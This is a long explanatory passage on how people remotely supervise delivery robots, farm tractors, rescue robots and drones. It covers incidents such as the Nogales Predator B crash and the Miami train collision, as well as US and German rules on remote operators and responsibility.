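Newer robots are faster. The American company Serve Robotics gives a top speed of 11 mph in its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*). Its rival Coco launched a robot that can reach 13 mph on roads and in bike lanes, according to Jones (2026), *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets*. The table shows how far each robot would travel at top speed before stopping for something its remote driver had just seen. The distances are based on a one-second reaction time, a half-second delay and braking at 3 metres per second squared.

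| Robot | Top speed | Distance before it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Starship, older model | 4 mph | 3 m |
| Serve, third generation | 11 mph | 11 m |
| Coco 2, on roads and bike lanes | 13 mph | 14 m |

Three metres is manageable on a pavement but 11 is too far, so the faster robots need to brake by themselves even when a person is steering. Serve's robots are designed to override a remote supervisor's command and stop if obeying it would risk a collision.

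South Korea limits delivery robots over 100 kg to 10 km/h and lighter ones to 15 km/h, according to 전 (2026), in *장마철에도 25분만에 '띵동'…로봇, 배달시장 '게임체인저' 부상*. The food delivery service Baemin made its new robot 8% lighter than the previous model, bringing it under 100 kg, as Ko (2026) reports in *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot*. But kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so the new robot at 15 km/h has about twice the kinetic energy of the old one at 10 km/h.

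### How much people drive delivery robots

The table compares five companies. Starship's figures come from its website, Serve's from its annual report, and Coco's mainly from Asplund's undated interview with its chief executive, Zach Rash, *Zach Rash & Daniel Singer, CEO & CBO of Coco Robotics*. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) describes the service in Seoul. The figures for Kiwibot, now called Robot.com, come from a 2019 San Francisco Chronicle report and may no longer apply.

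| Company | Who handles road crossings | Robots per person | Where the staff work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiwibot, 2019 | A person sets waypoints every few seconds | Up to 3 | Colombia |
| Coco | Remote drivers guided older robots; Coco 2 is meant to drive itself | Aim of 10 | Unclear |
| Serve | The robot, with a supervisor's help when necessary | Several | Partly outside the United States |
| Baemin | Unclear | More than 20 | Unclear |
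| Starship | The robot, though a person may confirm its decisions | "Tens" | Unclear |

Kiwibot's staff planned the whole trip, but the robot steered itself between waypoints, so this was remote assistance under Shi and colleagues' test. A robot can therefore depend almost completely on people without anyone driving it remotely.

Coco's public statements appear to conflict on how much its robots rely on people. In February 2026, Coco Robotics (2026) described its new robot as a shift from "human-guided robotics to full autonomy". But Coco's job advertisement *Head of Service Operations* describes teleoperators who "watch over every drive from pickup to dropoff". Both could be true if staff watch the new robots without steering them, or if the advertisement refers mainly to older robots.

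Rash says it is hard to give each operator more robots because Coco has to refund customers for cold food if helping one stalled robot out of ten delays the other deliveries by five minutes. Coco's software reduces idle time by switching operators between orders and between countries.

Serve's annual report says that supervisors can help at crossings, but not how often they do. It also describes human support as especially useful for "high consequence safety-critical decisions". That is franker than the robotaxi industry's best practice, which treats remote assistance as non-safety-critical. Serve doesn't rely on people alone, arguing that robots that depend mainly on human oversight cannot be as safe as possible because people make mistakes. Contractors, including some abroad, provide part of its remote piloting.

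Road crossings strongly affect staffing. Starship's *7 million deliveries and counting* reports around 150,000 crossings a day. If a person spent ten seconds confirming each one, the work would take more than 400 hours a day, or about 52 eight-hour shifts. An older Starship page describes its robots as "constantly monitored by a remote assistant". *The Salary Hiding Inside the Robot* (Jaimin, 2026), a newsletter post from June 2026, repeats a company figure of more than 125,000 daily crossings with nobody actively watching. Starship has probably reduced its monitoring over time, but the changing descriptions make it hard to tell what its staff do now.

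Baemin says its robots cover 99.2% of their distance without human intervention, and that one operator can oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three at the start. Lee reports that Baemin attributes the gains to assigning operators specific tasks when a robot needs help, instead of having them watch every robot continuously.

The robots drive themselves more than 7,000 km a month. If the same percentage applies, people are involved in about 56 km of driving a month, which would take 14 hours at 4 km/h. But a percentage of distance doesn't include the time a robot stands still while someone works out what to do, and a robot that travels 99% of its route by itself could still need help on every delivery.

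Rojas (2026) also claims in the headline of *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* that remote staff steer Baemin's robots "through every crosswalk". Lee's report, the article's source for its Baemin figures, does not support this claim.

### A robot in the wrong place

A stopped robot is much less dangerous than a stopped car, but it can still block someone's way. A wheelchair user needs a gap of about 90 cm, so a robot 60 cm wide blocks any pavement narrower than 1.5 metres. The wheelchair user may have to turn back or go into the road. A robot on a dropped kerb can also block a wheelchair user, even on a wide pavement. Several robots can also stop together. In August 2026 a group of Coco robots crowded a Chicago pavement after a "deployment error" caused them to reroute at the same time, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after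 'deployment error'* (2026).

#### The railway in Miami

On the evening of January 15, 2026, a train destroyed a Coco robot that had stopped on a railway crossing in Miami. Nobody was hurt. A witness said the robot had been there for about 15 minutes (FOX 7 Austin's *Caught on camera*, 2026). The witness also said a delivery driver had contacted Coco to report the robot's location (FOX Business' *SEE IT*).

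NDTV's *Food Delivery Robot Stuck On Tracks Demolished By Train In Miami* reports that Coco blamed a rare hardware failure. Briefly's *Delivery Robot Gets Stuck on Train Tracks, Gets Obliterated by Locomotive* quotes a statement from Coco that "human safety pilots" monitor its robots in real time and that the robots crossed those tracks several times a day. There is no evidence that a remote operator caused the stop. If the pilots were monitoring this robot as Coco says, they should have known it had stopped, but they could not drive a robot whose hardware had failed.

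They could still have called the railway. Signs at American level crossings give an emergency number for reporting obstructions, and 15 minutes is often long enough to warn a train's crew. It is unclear whether Coco called. Before a robot crosses, its remote team should have the crossing's number on screen and someone nearby who can move the robot. Serve has local "robot wranglers" for robots that get stuck, according to the Miami Herald, but they might not arrive before the train.

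#### The mobility scooter in West Hollywood

On September 12, 2025, a Serve delivery robot and Mark Chaney's mobility scooter collided in West Hollywood, California. Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, filmed the encounter. According to his account in FOX Business' *Man with cerebral palsy films delivery robot colliding with mobility scooter*, the robot kept blocking his way, cut in front of him and stopped, so that his scooter hit it, and then backed into the scooter.

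Serve said that nobody was controlling the robot remotely. According to Rojas, the company explained that software meant to predict pedestrians' movements and give way had instead put the robot in Chaney's path. This is plausible, since two people trying to give way to each other in a corridor can step to the same side several times, but only Serve's records could confirm it.

If Serve is right, a remote operator might have helped by keeping the robot still. But the software had no obvious reason to request help, because it had calculated that the robot was already giving way. A supervisor responsible for several deliveries could easily have been looking at another robot.

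#### The bus shelters in Chicago

In March 2026, two delivery robots crashed into glass bus shelters in Chicago within two days. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) describes both cases. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said three sensors on its robot had failed at once and did not blame a remote operator.

A remote operator was directly involved in the Coco crash. The company said that the operator had decided to go around a post by passing through the shelter, and that dull light had made the glass hard for the robot's sensors to detect. This is a clear public case of a remote operator choosing a blocked path, and there is no such case for robotaxis. The operator and the robot both missed the glass, which shows the main weakness of an onboard check.

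Coco gave its operators more training and told them never to drive robots through bus shelters, even when the way looks clear. Serve changed its software so that its robots slow down near shelters. Serve's approach seems more reliable, because it does not depend on an operator remembering a rule. A better solution would be a sensor that does not rely on light. A researcher at the University of Pennsylvania is developing one that uses sound, which glass reflects.

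### Tractors that stop for a picture

A driverless tractor typically works alone in a field, following a planned route. If its cameras detect something in the way, it stops and sends pictures to a person, who decides whether it can continue. The obstacle might be a clump of weeds, a fallen branch or a farm worker.

John Deere, the American tractor maker, introduced such a system in 2022. Six pairs of cameras covered the area around the tractor, and software took about a tenth of a second to classify each image and decide whether the tractor should continue. The farmer started the tractor with a phone and could view images and change settings remotely. Deere's newer equipment, announced in 2025, uses 16 cameras on its large tractors.

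Carbon Robotics, a Seattle company known for machines that kill weeds with lasers, offers a kit for existing tractors. Staff at its remote operations centre watch the tractors and deal with problems around the clock. A farmer knows the field and may recognise a patch of wet ground that looks harmless on a screen, but Carbon's staff see many more stopped tractors and do not have to leave another job to respond. When a tractor stops for an unfamiliar object, it might be best for the company's staff to look first and call the farmer if they are unsure.

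The person's main job here is to overrule detections, which Motional's robotaxi rule forbids. Overruling them is reasonable in a field because weeds often resemble obstacles and few people are nearby. But a large tractor can weigh more than ten tonnes, so wrongly clearing an image of someone lying in the crop could be fatal. Low speed makes the tractor easier to stop but does little to protect someone already in front of its wheels.

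Waiting is usually safe, but it delays the work. A tractor pulling a ten-metre-wide implement at 10 km/h covers about ten hectares an hour, so a five-minute stop leaves around 0.8 hectares undone. That may matter when rain is coming, but it is much easier to accept than a robotaxi blocking an ambulance. Similarly, a poor rural connection only makes the tractor wait longer.

A California workplace safety regulation from the 1970s requires an operator "stationed at the vehicular controls" of self-propelled farm equipment while it is moving under its own power. In 2022 the state board responsible for the rule rejected a request from Monarch, a maker of electric tractors, to change it. Monarch argued that removing the driver could protect workers from rollovers and pesticides. The strongest objection is that a driver can notice other workers in the field whom the cameras have missed. Comparing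 driverless tractors with ordinary ones in fields where crews are present would test both arguments better than trials in empty fields.

### Robots in disaster zones

Rescue robots work where sending a person would be dangerous, often over a poor connection to their operators. The US defence research agency DARPA recreated these conditions at the finals of its Robotics Challenge in Pomona, California, in June 2015. Twenty-three teams had an hour each to complete eight tasks with a robot they could not see directly. The robot had to drive a small vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut through a wall, do a surprise task, get past rubble and climb stairs.

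DARPA deliberately degraded communications between operators and robots once a robot went indoors. A connection of 9,600 bits per second stayed open, enough to send one small photograph every 30 seconds. A much faster link for pictures and sensor data worked only in one-second bursts, separated by gaps of up to 30 seconds. Operators could not steer continuously, so they had to send the robot a task, such as grasping a marked handle, and let it control its own joints.

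A South Korean team from the university KAIST won by completing all eight tasks in under 45 minutes. Its robot could kneel and roll on wheels, so it did not always have to balance on two feet. Many other robots fell. Christopher Atkeson of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues from several teams later reviewed the failures and found that operators' mistakes had contributed to many of them. They suggested that better interaction between people and robots would be the most cost-effective way to improve performance.

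The American roboticist Robin Murphy took robots to the World Trade Center in 2001 and has studied their use in many disasters since. In a study of a rescue exercise in Miami, published in 2004, Jennifer Burke, Murphy and colleagues found that operators spent more time working out the state of the robot and its surroundings than steering it. The operators had difficulty fitting the robot's view into their picture of the whole site, and made up for this by talking to teammates.

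Murphy therefore recommends at least two people for one ground robot in a search. One can steer while the other studies the video for victims and signs of danger. In Murphy's experiments, people searched much better when they worked together and talked about what they saw. This is the opposite of robotaxi companies' fan-out, because the aim is to get more from a single robot rather than to save labour.

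Later trials needed fewer staff because the robots did more on their own. In the final of DARPA's Subterranean Challenge in 2021, each team sent several robots into tunnels and caves to find objects, but only one person was allowed to supervise them. The robots dropped radio relays as they went and kept exploring when they lost contact. The two best teams each scored 23 of a possible 40 points, so one person could supervise a useful but incomplete search.

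At the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, the operators of a remote device for collecting melted fuel stopped work in September 2024 when its cameras failed to send pictures. They replaced the cameras and recovered a fragment weighing about 0.7 grams in November. Stopping for weeks was the right choice because nothing in the reactor required a quick response.

Operators on Earth cannot steer a Mars rover continuously, because a signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to arrive. NASA's staff normally send the rover a set of waypoints, and it avoids obstacles between them. In December 2025 an AI model chose the waypoints for two drives by the Perseverance rover. Engineers checked the commands in a simulation and approved the route before sending them.

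### What applies to cars

Short instructions like those used in DARPA's contest and on Mars also work for cars with a poor connection. Unlike a Mars rover, however, a car has to keep checking that its path is clear of traffic.

Murphy's findings also support adding a second person for difficult robotaxi requests. Talking helps rescue teams notice more when they search an unfamiliar place, but for some requests, such as checking a school bus's signals, the two agents should answer separately first and discuss the scene only if they disagree.

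The figures for how many robots one person can supervise do not apply to cars. Seoul's delivery robots move slowly around a small area, and a slow response from a remote operator usually only delays a delivery. People can also push a small robot out of the way when it gets stuck. Rojas cites a study of online videos in which seven pedestrians did this. A stalled car may need a tow truck, so a robotaxi company has to plan for recovery crews as well as remote staff.

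## Drones and their remote pilots

A stopped delivery robot can wait on the pavement for hours, but an aircraft uses energy to stay in the air. A drone with rotors can hover until its battery runs low, while a fixed-wing drone can only circle. Operators therefore have to decide before take-off what a drone will do if they lose contact with it.

### When the link fails in the air

| Lost-link response | Works best when | Main weakness |
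|---|---|---|
| Hover or circle | The interruption lasts a few seconds | Uses energy the drone may need to get home |
| Return to base | The way back is clear and the battery has enough charge | A headwind or a new obstacle on the route |
| Land immediately | There is open ground below | Nobody has checked the landing spot |
| Fly to a prepared site | The company has surveyed sites along the route | The site may be occupied |
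| Release a parachute | The drone can no longer fly under control | The wind decides where it comes down |

A drone can try several of these in order, for example by hovering for ten seconds and then returning. Its battery must hold enough reserve for the return. From three miles away, a drone flying at 15 metres per second needs about five and a half minutes to get home in still air, but eleven and a half against a wind of 8 metres per second. A parachute is a poor response when the lost link is the only problem. If it lowers a drone at 5 metres per second from a height of 100 metres, the same wind carries the drone 160 metres sideways.

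Large drones fly in the same airspace as airliners, so air traffic controllers also need to know what a drone will do if it loses contact with its pilot. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) describes the procedure for a Predator B, a surveillance drone with a 66-foot wingspan that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) flew along the Mexican border. If the aircraft lost its link, it would turn to a preset heading and climb at full power for 51 seconds, unless it was already near or above a preset altitude. It would then fly at that altitude to a point 2.5 nautical miles away, and from there follow a series of stored waypoints.

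The Predator B could not land by itself, so if the crew never regained contact, the aircraft would run out of fuel and crash somewhere along the route. A contractor had chosen the waypoints using an internet satellite map, and some of the map's images were one to three years old. Neither the contractor nor CBP used any other method to confirm that the waypoints avoided populated areas.

The altitude preset for a lost link was another hazard. On the night one of these aircraft crashed, a pilot had set it to 9,000 feet, although the aircraft was supposed to stay between 14,000 and 16,000 feet, in airspace restricted for its use. Even with a working engine, the aircraft would probably have descended among other traffic if it lost its link. In a letter to CBP, *Safety Recommendation* (2007), the NTSB wrote that pilots did not know the path their aircraft would first take after losing its link.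 It recommended routes that would end at a safe place to crash.

### From the stick to an approved plan

A pilot who flies by stick and throttle makes every correction, so delay on the link causes the same weaving as in a remotely driven car. With an autopilot, the pilot sets a heading, altitude and speed and the aircraft holds them. The Predator B's backup satellite link allowed only this kind of control. If the pilot sets waypoints instead, the aircraft flies itself between them. With more automation, the software plans the whole flight and the pilot approves it, or the software goes ahead unless the pilot objects.

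More automation does not always give better results. In a 2002 experiment, Heath Ruff, Sundaram Narayanan and Mark Draper had 12 people look for targets with one, two or four simulated drones. They either controlled the drones manually, approved the software's suggestions, or could veto them before the software acted. For half the participants, 5% of the suggestions were wrong. Participants performed clearly better when approving suggestions than when using manual control or the veto. One likely reason is that having to approve each step keeps people checking the suggestions, whereas with a veto they can let a bad one through by doing nothing.

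### The crash near Nogales

On April 25, 2006, a Predator B crashed near Nogales, Arizona, during a night flight controlled from a ground station about 40 miles away at Sierra Vista. The station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot, who worked for the aircraft's manufacturer, General Atomics, normally flew from one, while a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the other.

Each console had a "condition lever". On the console flying the aircraft, the forward position kept the engine running and the middle position cut off its fuel. On the camera console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris and usually sat in the middle, which locked the iris. If the pilot transferred control of the aircraft to the camera console while its lever was still in the middle, the engine lost its fuel and stopped.

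The table combines the recorded data with what the pilot later told investigators.

| Time | What happened | What the pilot knew |
|---|---|---|
| 3:00 am | The pilot took over from a colleague | The briefing was normal and nothing had changed |
| Before 3:33 | The first console's lower screen went blank, then returned with frozen data | The console had locked up |
| 3:32:57 | The pilot transferred control to the second console, whose lever was in the middle | The ignition and stability system were on; the pilot had not matched the levers |
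| 3:33:01 | An engine-out warning appeared | The aircraft was not holding its altitude, for no obvious reason (the pilot gave no exact time for noticing this) |
| 3:33:48 | A speed warning appeared, and the nose pitched up and then down | Still no explanation |
| 3:35:03 | The station lost all data and video | The crew had decided to trigger the lost-link procedure |
| About 3:50 | The aircraft hit a hillside | Its location was unknown to the pilot |

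A pilot on board would have heard the engine stop. On the ground, the only sound was a tone that the system used for every fault, and a technician in the station who heard it thought the satellite link had dropped. The second console's main display was not showing engine data because camera operators do not need it. Another screen showed the warning, but it was listed with several other warnings in no order of urgency.

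The pilot told the technician that the second console had locked up too, but NTSB investigators found from the recorded data that it was working. If it had locked up, switching off the ground transmitter would have been sensible, because the aircraft would have climbed and waited on its stored route. The investigators concluded that a pilot who quickly recognised the engine failure should have been able to restart the engine.

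Switching off the transmitter made that much harder. The aircraft began its lost-link route but could only glide. To save its battery, it had already shut down the transponder that reported its altitude to controllers and the satellite link required for an automatic restart. An instructor pilot came in shortly afterwards and saw that the console's controls were in the wrong positions. By then the aircraft was too low for the station's radio signal to reach it.

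The drone glided for about 17 minutes, partly through airspace open to other aircraft, and came down within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. The pilot told controllers about the lost link but not about the descent, and neither the pilot nor the controllers declared an emergency.

#### Whose mistake it was

The NTSB said the probable causes were that the pilot had not used the checklist for switching consoles and that no instructor was in the station. The checklist required the pilot to match the levers and to have a pilot in each seat, ready to switch back. The pilot admitted being in a "hurry". CBP had approved this pilot only on condition that an instructor was present, but the instructor was in a building across the ramp.

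The pilot had 3,571 flying hours, but only 27 were on the Predator B. Another 519 were on the earlier Predator A, whose console has no lever that needs matching. The training records showed that the pilot had not completed the modules on handovers, either on the ground or in the air.

There had also been plenty of warning about the consoles. A log listed 16 lockups since December 2005. When the first console failed to connect before this flight, the technician swapped processor cards between the two consoles, which seemed to fix the problem, and the aircraft took off almost two hours late. In July 2004, the engine of a very similar Coast Guard drone had stopped when its crew switched operating positions, though that crew was able to restart it.

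Blaming the pilot explains only part of the accident, because a design that fails whenever someone in a hurry skips a step will fail again. The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) lists 22 recommendations, and the first is to modify the system so that nobody can shut down the engine by accident. A proposed fix for General Atomics' equipment would block a transfer of control while the levers were in different positions. The NTSB could not judge whether it worked, because CBP and the company had not released the details. In another case, in August 2006, a Predator pilot in Nevada reached for the landing gear control, pressed the wrong switch and turned off the engine, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Predator accident report released*.

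#### Taking over a machine in an unknown state

Before a transfer, the new console should compare its controls with the machine's current settings and block the transfer if they differ. A remote driver has the same problem when taking over a car if the remote steering wheel doesn't match the car's steering angle. Tesla lets its operators take control only at 2 mph or less, so they have time to notice a mismatch, unlike the Predator pilot.

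The Nogales crew might also have recovered the aircraft if they had suspected the transfer. The warning appeared four seconds after the pilot switched consoles. When something goes wrong that soon after a change of control, the change is the most likely cause, and the best first step is usually to check or undo it. Here, that would have meant comparing the levers, but the crew moved on to a second emergency procedure intended for a running engine.

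### Handovers between crews and stations

Long flights make handovers routine. The Predator B typically flew for 14 hours, and its pilots changed places every couple of hours. Each new pilot inherited settings that someone else had chosen. On the Nogales flight, another pilot had entered the lost-link altitude, and one of the pilots had moved a lost-link waypoint during the flight. A pilot who is told that nothing has changed still doesn't know whether the existing settings are right. It would be safer for the two pilots to read the lost-link route and altitude aloud and compare them with the aircraft's position.

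Control of a military drone may also pass between crews in distant places. A crew near the runway often handles take-off and landing, because the delay on a satellite link is too long for manual flying close to the ground. After take-off, this crew hands the aircraft over to another that may be on a different continent. In a 2004 review of military drone accidents, Kevin Williams, a researcher at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), described one such handover between two stations. The crew did the checklist steps in the wrong order and turned off both the engine and the stability system, and the Predator dived and crashed.

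These cases can't show how often handovers fail, because nobody counted the thousands that went well. But in Williams's case and at Nogales, the aircraft had been flying normally until the handover. A company that switches drones between pilots to even out their workload will have more handovers, so it needs to make each one simple.

### One pilot and several drones

Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Dervon Chang (2005) tested 36 licensed pilots on simulated military missions with one drone and with two. The pilots had to navigate, search for targets and watch for system failures. Some had an autopilot, and some had sounds that alerted them to failures. Both aids improved performance by reducing the pilots' workload and the interference between tasks. The alerts mattered because a pilot searching one drone's picture is not looking at the other drone's gauges. Cummings and Mitchell also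 found that drones spent far longer waiting for someone to notice they needed attention than waiting in a queue.

Delivery is simpler because the pilot doesn't have to search for anything. At Zipline, Wing and Amazon, software plans the route, flies it and releases the package. Staff on the ground load the drone, and remote pilots monitor several flights and can step in. Zipline's and Wing's drones lower the package on a line, so they don't have to land at a customer's home.

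Flytrex, which flies six-rotor drones around Dallas, works in a similar way. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that one of its remote pilots, Trevor Wischnewsky, watches up to 10 drones at a time. The drones deliver within three miles. Flytrex requires its pilots to hold an FAA drone certificate and complete several weeks of training so that they can take over a drone if necessary. Wischnewsky recalled bringing a drone back when the wind rose suddenly seconds after take-off.

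The figure of 10 comes from one pilot's description of busy periods, so it may not be Flytrex's average or its limit. Comparable current figures for Zipline, Wing and Amazon are lacking.

A ratio of drones to pilots that works on a calm day can fail in high wind. If a storm reaches ten drones at once and the pilot spends 20 seconds on each, the last one waits three minutes, during which it would fly 2.7 km at 15 metres per second. A pilot therefore needs a single command that sends every drone home, and the drones need to be able to turn back by themselves.

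Flytrex and other operators already leave some of the coordination to software, which shares their flight plans and keeps the drones apart automatically. The companies now have nearly 10,000 overlapping flights a month, according to a company announcement in sUAS News, *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026). If pilots settled each overlap in a one-minute phone call, the calls would take about 167 hours a month.

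That works only for obstacles the systems have data on. On October 1, 2025, two Amazon drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. A remote pilot could hardly have spotted the crane in time to save the first drone. Supervision might have helped prevent the second collision, since losing one drone is a good reason to hold or divert the next on that route. Whether the pilot could have done so depends on how far apart the drones were and how quickly the pilot learned of the first crash.

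### Part 108 and the shrinking role of the pilot

Under current American rules for small drones, known as Part 107, one pilot flies one drone and normally has to keep it in sight. Companies that fly beyond visual line of sight need special permission. On August 7, 2025, the FAA proposed new rules, known as Part 108, to make such flights routine below 400 feet.

Part 108 was still not final on December 3, 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final version had been with the White House office that reviews regulations since July 10. By law, the FAA has until December 7 to issue the rule. The agency missed its deadline for the proposal by almost a year, so it may miss this one too.

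The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two roles that would replace the pilot under the proposal. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation, including staff training. Flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary for safety. Neither would need a pilot certificate. The fact sheet lists these roles under the rules for larger, riskier operations, but the NAAA, which represents crop-spraying pilots, reads the proposal as requiring both roles in smaller operations too.

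The drone news site DroneXL (2025) concluded that the FAA does not expect anyone to pilot a drone under Part 108 and that a supervisor would only make sure the automation was working. That is a fair description of an ordinary flight, but it leaves out the coordinator's duty to intervene. Intervening might mean ordering a drone to return or land rather than taking the controls.

The proposal sets no fixed number of drones per person. The lawyer Sarah Nilsson explains in *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (2025) that a company could not assign a coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. The FAA would judge plans to fly several drones at once case by case. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a delivery company with a permit, the simpler of two kinds of authorisation, could have at most 100 drones across all its coordinators.

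Commercial UAV News expects one person to oversee "tens or even hundreds" of drones under the new rules. The proposal doesn't rule this out, but the emergency condition could keep the number much lower. A coordinator who can watch 100 drones in good weather may manage only ten when a storm arrives, unless the drones handle the storm themselves. The number will depend largely on what evidence the FAA accepts and whether companies must test their staff with many drones in trouble at once.

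Dropping the pilot certificate may matter less than it seems. The Nogales pilot had a commercial certificate and was a qualified flight instructor, but lacked training on the particular console. Part 108 would make companies responsible for that training. The weakness is that companies would also have to enforce their own rules. At Nogales, CBP had required an instructor to be present, but the instructor wasn't in the room. After that crash, the NTSB recommended that a backup pilot, or someone equally effective, be readily available. Delivery drones are much lighter than the 10,000-pound Predator B, but Part 108 would allow aircraft of up to 1,320 pounds, compared with 55 pounds under Part 107.

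The most disputed part of the proposal is its rules on when drones and other aircraft must give way to each other. Drones would have to give way to any aircraft that broadcasts its position by radio. Aircraft that don't broadcast would sometimes have to give way to drones, though not near airports or over the most densely populated areas. A pilot on board may struggle to see a small drone in time, and a coordinator watching a screen cannot see an aircraft that sends no signal. The FAA reopened public comments on this question in January 2026. Ryan notes that federal auditors later found gaps in the agency's plans for preventing collisions between drones and other aircraft.

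### The European approach

European Union rules still include a remote pilot, defined as someone who either flies the drone by hand or monitors an automatic flight and can change its course at any time. For most flights beyond visual line of sight, a company needs authorisation from its national aviation authority, based on an assessment of the risks to people on the ground and to other aircraft. The company may propose that one pilot supervise several drones, but it has to explain how that pilot would cope if several needed attention at once.

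The FAA's case-by-case review could lead to similar ratios, since a flight coordinator would also have to be able to intervene. The clearer difference is that European rules still make the individual pilot responsible for conducting the flight safely, while Part 108 would shift most of that responsibility to the company.

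## Licences, rules and responsibility

Traffic law is built around a driver, who holds the licence, pays the fines and can go to prison for killing someone. When a remote operator helps a driverless car, a court or regulator has to decide whether that person is the driver and, if not, who is responsible for what the car does.

### Who the driver is

Legislators have mostly treated a person who steers or brakes a car remotely as its driver. When a remote worker only gives advice, the automated driving system (ADS) drives the car. Software can't pay a fine, so legislators have had to make a person or company legally responsible for it. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the ADS as the vehicle's operator for traffic offences, whether or not the owner is on board.

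That law makes Waymo responsible for the Austin case, in which a car passed a stopped school bus after an agent in Michigan wrongly answered that the bus's signals were not active. If the agent had steered the car past the bus, the agent would legally have been its driver, even though the mistake and the danger to the children would have been much the same.

The difference is reasonable because Waymo can do far more than the agent to prevent a repeat. It wrote the question, chose what the agent could see and decided how much the answer would affect the car's behaviour. But a company's legal duties may then depend on how it describes a job. A firm that calls its staff "advisers" avoids many of the rules for drivers, even if their answers decide when a car moves.

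### California's two kinds of remote staff

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new autonomous vehicle rules on April 28, 2026. The DMV calls them the most comprehensive in the country (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The rules use the SAE definitions of remote assistance and remote driving. The table is based on the DMV's January draft of the rules for testing, *Express Terms* (2026), and the Assembly Transportation Committee's June summary of the final rules, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

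| Requirement | Remote assistant | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| DMV permit | None | One for each person |
| Driving licence | Any valid licence | Valid for the type of vehicle, held for three years |
| Driving record | No set standard | At most one violation point, no injury crash while at fault, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years |
| Training | Certified for each type of request | Certified for each type of driving task |
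| Fatigue | No set standard | Company must describe how it limits fatigue; truck drivers may drive 11 hours in a 14-hour shift |

California's DMV originally proposed permits for assistants too. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) gives two reasons for dropping this proposal: assistants do not perform the driving task, and they change jobs so often that individual permits would burden companies. The first reason follows from the definitions. The second is weaker, because high turnover means more of the people answering requests are new to the work.

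Tesla's operators would need permits to drive its driverless test cars in California, but Waymo's agents do not need them as long as they only advise the cars. If Waymo's tool for getting a car to the shoulder at 2 mph sent commands directly to the car's controller, the agents using it would also need permits.

Companies must give the DMV a description and photographs of the equipment their remote staff use, such as steering wheels, joysticks and keyboards. These are useful for judging a workstation but not enough to determine who is driving under the test of Shi and colleagues, because a photograph does not show which part of the vehicle's software uses the input.

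California also requires assistants to be able to immobilise a car and bring it to a controlled stop in its current path, but SAE lists braking as an example of remote driving. If the stop command goes to the ADS, the assistant is still advising, but the ADS might then be able to override the command. If it goes straight to the brakes, the assistant is briefly doing part of a driver's job. Firefighters need a stop command that always works, so it would make sense to treat emergency stops as a separate category, as some researchers do.

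#### Links, staffing and emergency calls

A company testing driverless cars must monitor the communication link continuously, using more than one network. It must also explain what the car does if the link weakens, and how many people will respond if the car stops, where they will come from and how quickly. In CalMatters' transcript *Assembly Standing Committee on Transportation* (2026), Miguel Acosta of the DMV told legislators that companies must report their latency thresholds and how they set staffing levels. The rules for the link set no maximum delay, so each company picks its own limit, which the DMV can question.

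SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, objected that the draft rules set no limit on how many vehicles one remote driver could operate. It also pointed out that ordinary drivers have to pass a test in a vehicle, while companies would judge for themselves whether their remote drivers and equipment were good enough. The second objection is stronger, because an independent test could reveal a poor display or a slow link that a company had grown used to. The first matters less because companies already have their own reasons not to have one person steer two cars at once, which nobody can do well.

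Since July 1, 2026, companies must answer first responders' calls to their emergency lines within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must have situational awareness of the vehicle. During San Francisco's power cut, one dispatcher waited 53 minutes. Waymo's agents do not watch cars continuously, so whoever answers has to find the right car and understand the scene during the call.

#### Violations and stoppages

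Police in California can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) gives July 1 as the starting date, while the Assembly committee's summary gives January 1. The company has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer believed the car had endangered people.

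The notice has no set penalty, but the DMV can use its new powers to limit a company's fleet size, area or hours, or require an employee in the car. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, which made it reluctant to act over smaller problems. A notice records the alleged violation and confirms that the automated technology was engaged. The committee's list of its contents does not include whether a remote assistant had just advised the car, so the DMV would have to ask for that separately.

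Companies must also report "immobilizations", which are stops in an active traffic lane that end only when someone retrieves the car or drives it, in person or remotely. Cars that wait for advice and then drive on do not count, so the DMV would not learn how long they had blocked the road. Waymo's cars made 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco power cut, but people had to move only 64 cars, so at most about 4% of the stops would count as immobilizations.

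### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany allowed driverless vehicles on approved routes and in approved areas in July 2021. Luther's *Sondernewsletter Autonomes Fahren* explains that nobody has to drive such a vehicle, but a natural person must act as its technical supervisor and be able to intervene. The supervisor is not a driver, and under the Road Traffic Act, published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, the vehicle must drive itself without the supervisor constantly watching it.

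The Act deals directly with advice that leads a car to break a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid white line when that is the only way past a van blocking a narrow street.

1. The vehicle stops in a minimal risk condition, because it may not decide by itself to break the rule.
2. It proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it.
3. The supervisor decides whether to approve the manoeuvre.
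4. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre, the vehicle has to check it and refuse if it would endanger anyone.

German law thus requires the onboard check that American companies describe as a feature of their own designs.

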